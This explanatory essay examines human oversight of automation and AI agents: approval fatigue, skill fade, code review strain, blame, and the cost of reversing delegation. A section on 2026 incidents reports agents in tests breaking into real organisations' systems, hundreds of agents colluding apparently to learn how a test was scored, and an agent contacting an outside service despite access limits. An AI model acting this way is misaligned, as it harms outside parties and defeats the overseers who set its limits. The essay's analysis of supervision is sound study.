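Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. A common remedy was to make operators write down readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

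Her most serious objection is that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, the operators cannot reliably tell which of its decisions are wrong. She called checking the computer in this situation "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

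Automation can make a plant safer even if its operators get worse at handling emergencies. Suppose operators face 100 emergencies a year and mishandle 5% of them, causing five accidents. If automation cuts the emergencies to ten, but the operators are out of practice and mishandle 30%, there will be three accidents. If automation cuts the emergencies only to 20, the same error rate will cause six accidents, making the plant slightly more dangerous than before.

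Bainbridge suggested having operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She thought that a computer whose decisions people have to check in detail should make them at a pace and by a method people can follow, even if that is less efficient. A plant needs a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

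### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its speed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot switched itself off. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, high above the Atlantic. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.

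Pilots can usually recover from a stall by lowering the nose. A stall alarm sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but the crew never regained control. The plane hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, and all 228 people on board died.

French investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, blamed the first violent movements of the controls on "the startle effect and the emotional shock". Within a minute, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the crew had suffered a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation". They had no time to build up a picture of the situation, as Bainbridge's operators used to do before a shift.

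The case fits the rest of her argument less well because nobody had trained the co-pilots to fly by hand at that altitude when the speed readings fail, so they had no such skill to lose. Airlines probably saw little need for this training while the autopilot did that part of the flying. The cockpit also made the problem harder to understand. It did not directly show the angle at which the wings met the air, and the stall alarm stopped when the measured speed became very low. At one point, a pilot correctly lowered the nose and the alarm started again.

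### Why AI agents may be harder to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues believe AI agents have the same problem, but worse. An autopilot does a few well-defined things, while an agent can write plans, choose tools, change files and exchange messages with other agents, all faster than anyone can read. Its user is also supposed to catch its mistakes while trying to get the task finished.

Suppose the tenant's agent asks her to approve each step of getting her boiler fixed. The first 40 requests are to open an email, save a document or check a date, and she approves them all. The 41st is to accept the landlord's final offer. She may approve that too, because she is now clicking without reading, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. If she does read the request, she may not remember what the landlord offered earlier or why the agent rejected it. She would then have lost situation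 awareness, the researchers' term for an up-to-date understanding of what is going on. After a year of relying on the agent, she may also have forgotten how to negotiate.

They add that AI companies can treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well, and train later versions on them. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, this training could favour plans that are easy to skim rather than easy to check.

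This position paper reports no experiment of its own. It cites research in which experienced programmers felt distant from the code they had to review and assumed that an agent would follow its plan, which supports the claims about fatigue and lost awareness. The evidence that skills fade comes mostly from older automation and from studies of chatbots, including the disputed one on brain activity. To show that supervising agents weakens the supervisor's skills, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test them without the agent.

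Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for its user to judge, whereas an agent acts while its user tries to keep track of a long plan. Their reply shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. They also suggest ways to help, such as breaks, rotating staff between tasks, and not letting people approve work they benefit from. An employer could also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether supervisors catch them. This would measure attention directly, but it is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the results.

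### What users approve and when they interrupt

Field data suggest that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The median stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. But the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

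New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users keep watching and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who don't approve steps in advance will also have more to interrupt. The figures don't show how many mistakes users missed.

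Outside Claude Code, Anthropic looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of these actions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. But people were involved less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), and complex tasks are probably harder to supervise well. Anthropic had Claude classify the actions and could not see all the ways its customers checked the agents' work.

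Later data from the same company suggest that step-by-step approval is a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when testers had seen 50 or more requests.

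The testers were working in an artificial environment, not on projects they cared about, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check. In the same study, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests will not keep people safe, but he notes that the check let the other 11% through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

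Users were much more critical when the agent showed them a whole plan, rejecting 39% of the plans. They may have rejected some only because they changed their minds, but the contrast suggests that people judge better when asked a few important questions than when asked hundreds of trivial ones. The study therefore seems to strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case against approving every step.

The change also leaves people less involved in the work. Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. In October 2026 the company announced that it would make the automated check the default in most of its Claude apps. Someone still has to notice when the check itself goes wrong, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms.

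### When AI writes code faster than people can read it

The most detailed evidence from a workplace comes from a mid-sized software company that gave its staff unlimited AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed monthly. The company reached it after ten months, by which time, according to its own labels, AI was responsible for about 90% of the changes. Some of the increase had other causes. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for company-wide trends, they estimated a gain of about 46%.

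At most software companies, a colleague reads each change before it joins the main code. Here the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

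The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. If comments are a fair sign of careful reading, the average review became less careful.

No obvious problems appeared. Developers accepted about the same share of changes into the main code as before, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. These results might seem to suggest that the company had never needed so much human review.

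But a steady merge rate means little when the test for merging has become easier. A steady revert rate is also weak evidence, because developers reverse a faulty change only if they notice the fault. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. Reviewers catch 50 of them, and developers later find and reverse another 20, which leaves 30 in the software. Now suppose reviewers catch only 20. The other 80 get through, but developers read so little of the code that they again find and reverse only 20, which leaves 60. The revert rate is 2% in both cases, even though the number of remaining faults has doubled.

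Reverts also mostly reveal faults that cause trouble quickly. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a failure that prompts a revert. He and colleagues had no data on defects or service failures, and they claim only that the company avoided a sudden drop in quality. Reassuringly, their findings do suggest that reviewers were no more lenient with AI code than with other code. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than comparable changes, and they attracted about 9% more comments from people.

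Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that reviewers' comments per line of code in leading AI projects fell between early 2024 and mid-2026, by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. AI may use more lines to do the same job, which would lower the rate even if reviewers were just as careful. People also still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source software, reports that most changes written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster than core members did.

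Bodkin and colleagues are mainly worried about companies that use AI to develop more AI. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose an oral examination in which independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain its design, its behaviour and their main decisions without help from AI. Nobody would have to explain everything alone, but someone on the team would have to understand each important part. If the team failed, the company could not release anything that depended on the work until they understood it.

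This would test understanding directly, which revert rates and comment counts can't do. But it would take up researchers' time, and the proposal includes no trial. A company under pressure from rivals would have little reason to adopt it alone.

### Who takes the blame

A company can benefit from a nominal supervisor who achieves little, because she can take the blame when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish's "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) uses flight 447 as one example. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but Elish argued that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

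Air France and Airbus both blamed the pilots for the crash, and a court acquitted the companies in 2023. In May 2026 an appeal court found them guilty of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the earlier court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. The court fined each company the maximum, which was only €225,000. Both companies planned to appeal, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026). The ruling shows that a court can hold companies responsible for a crash they blame on the person at the controls, but it came 17 years after the crash.

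Sometimes the person supervising an automated system has done something wrong. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but did not identify her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers alert. The company had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

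Supervisors should still be held responsible. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked the machine more and showed less automation bias. But accountability only helps when supervisors have time to read the work and know how to judge it. A developer who approves twice as many changes as she used to because her employer set a target has less control over what goes wrong, even though she is still accountable for every approval.

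### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In 2026, some companies that build the most capable agents failed to keep their own systems within limits. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them.

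In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation reporting that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. At 30 seconds per message or file, one person would have needed more than 14 working weeks to get through them all, which is a real example of the volume problem that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

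On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The incidents dated back to April. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests by outside groups and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced in August that it had taken a two-week pause from the training that prepares its newest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

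On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot despite limits on its internet access, and the company stopped that training run. Within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use of tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. At the end of the month *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

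People who think delegation has gone too far can point out that agents attacked outsiders without permission, and that OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to trace it to its own agents. Those who think people remain in charge can answer that the companies stopped the systems and gave up valuable time to do so. Both are right, because the companies could still intervene but were slow to notice that anything was wrong.

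The pauses are weaker evidence about systems that other people already depend on. OpenAI mostly halted its own development work, and no hospital or bank had organised its staff around a model that was still in training. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that prominent incidents involved models the companies had not released publicly. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not cover those incidents.

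### What it costs to go back

How hard it is to take back a delegated task depends largely on whether the people who used to do it are still there. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The finance workers' union objected that calls were increasing. In August, before the staff and their knowledge were gone, the bank apologised, admitted it had misjudged how many staff it needed, and let the affected workers keep their jobs.

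The Swedish payments company Klarna waited longer. Early in 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting customer service staff again. It kept the assistant, so this was only a partial return. New staff can also learn customer service fairly quickly, whereas a hospital that had stopped training radiologists would have to wait years for new ones.

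Better evidence of the full cost comes from a company that lost ordinary computer systems, not AI. In March 2019 hackers attacked Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees. Staff went back to pen and paper, and some plants switched production lines to manual operation. The BBC reported that retired workers came back to help run things the old way, and that the attack had cost the company about £45 million by June. Norsk Hydro could keep working because its machines still had manual controls and some people remembered how to use them.

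If AI raises each developer's output by 46%, a software company that gave it up would need about 146 developers to complete as many changes as 100 do now, or would have to accept about a third less output (1/1.46 is 0.68). This rough estimate excludes the time developers would need to understand code they had approved without reading, and the customers the company might lose to a competitor that kept its AI.

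Few organisations know how difficult or expensive it would be to go back to working without AI, because they have never had to do it. They could learn part of the answer by turning a system off for a day, when mistakes would do little harm, and seeing which work stops. A bank, for example, could find out whether its remaining loan officers can still decide an application without the software. A one-day test would not show how fast skills fade or how long it takes to train new staff.
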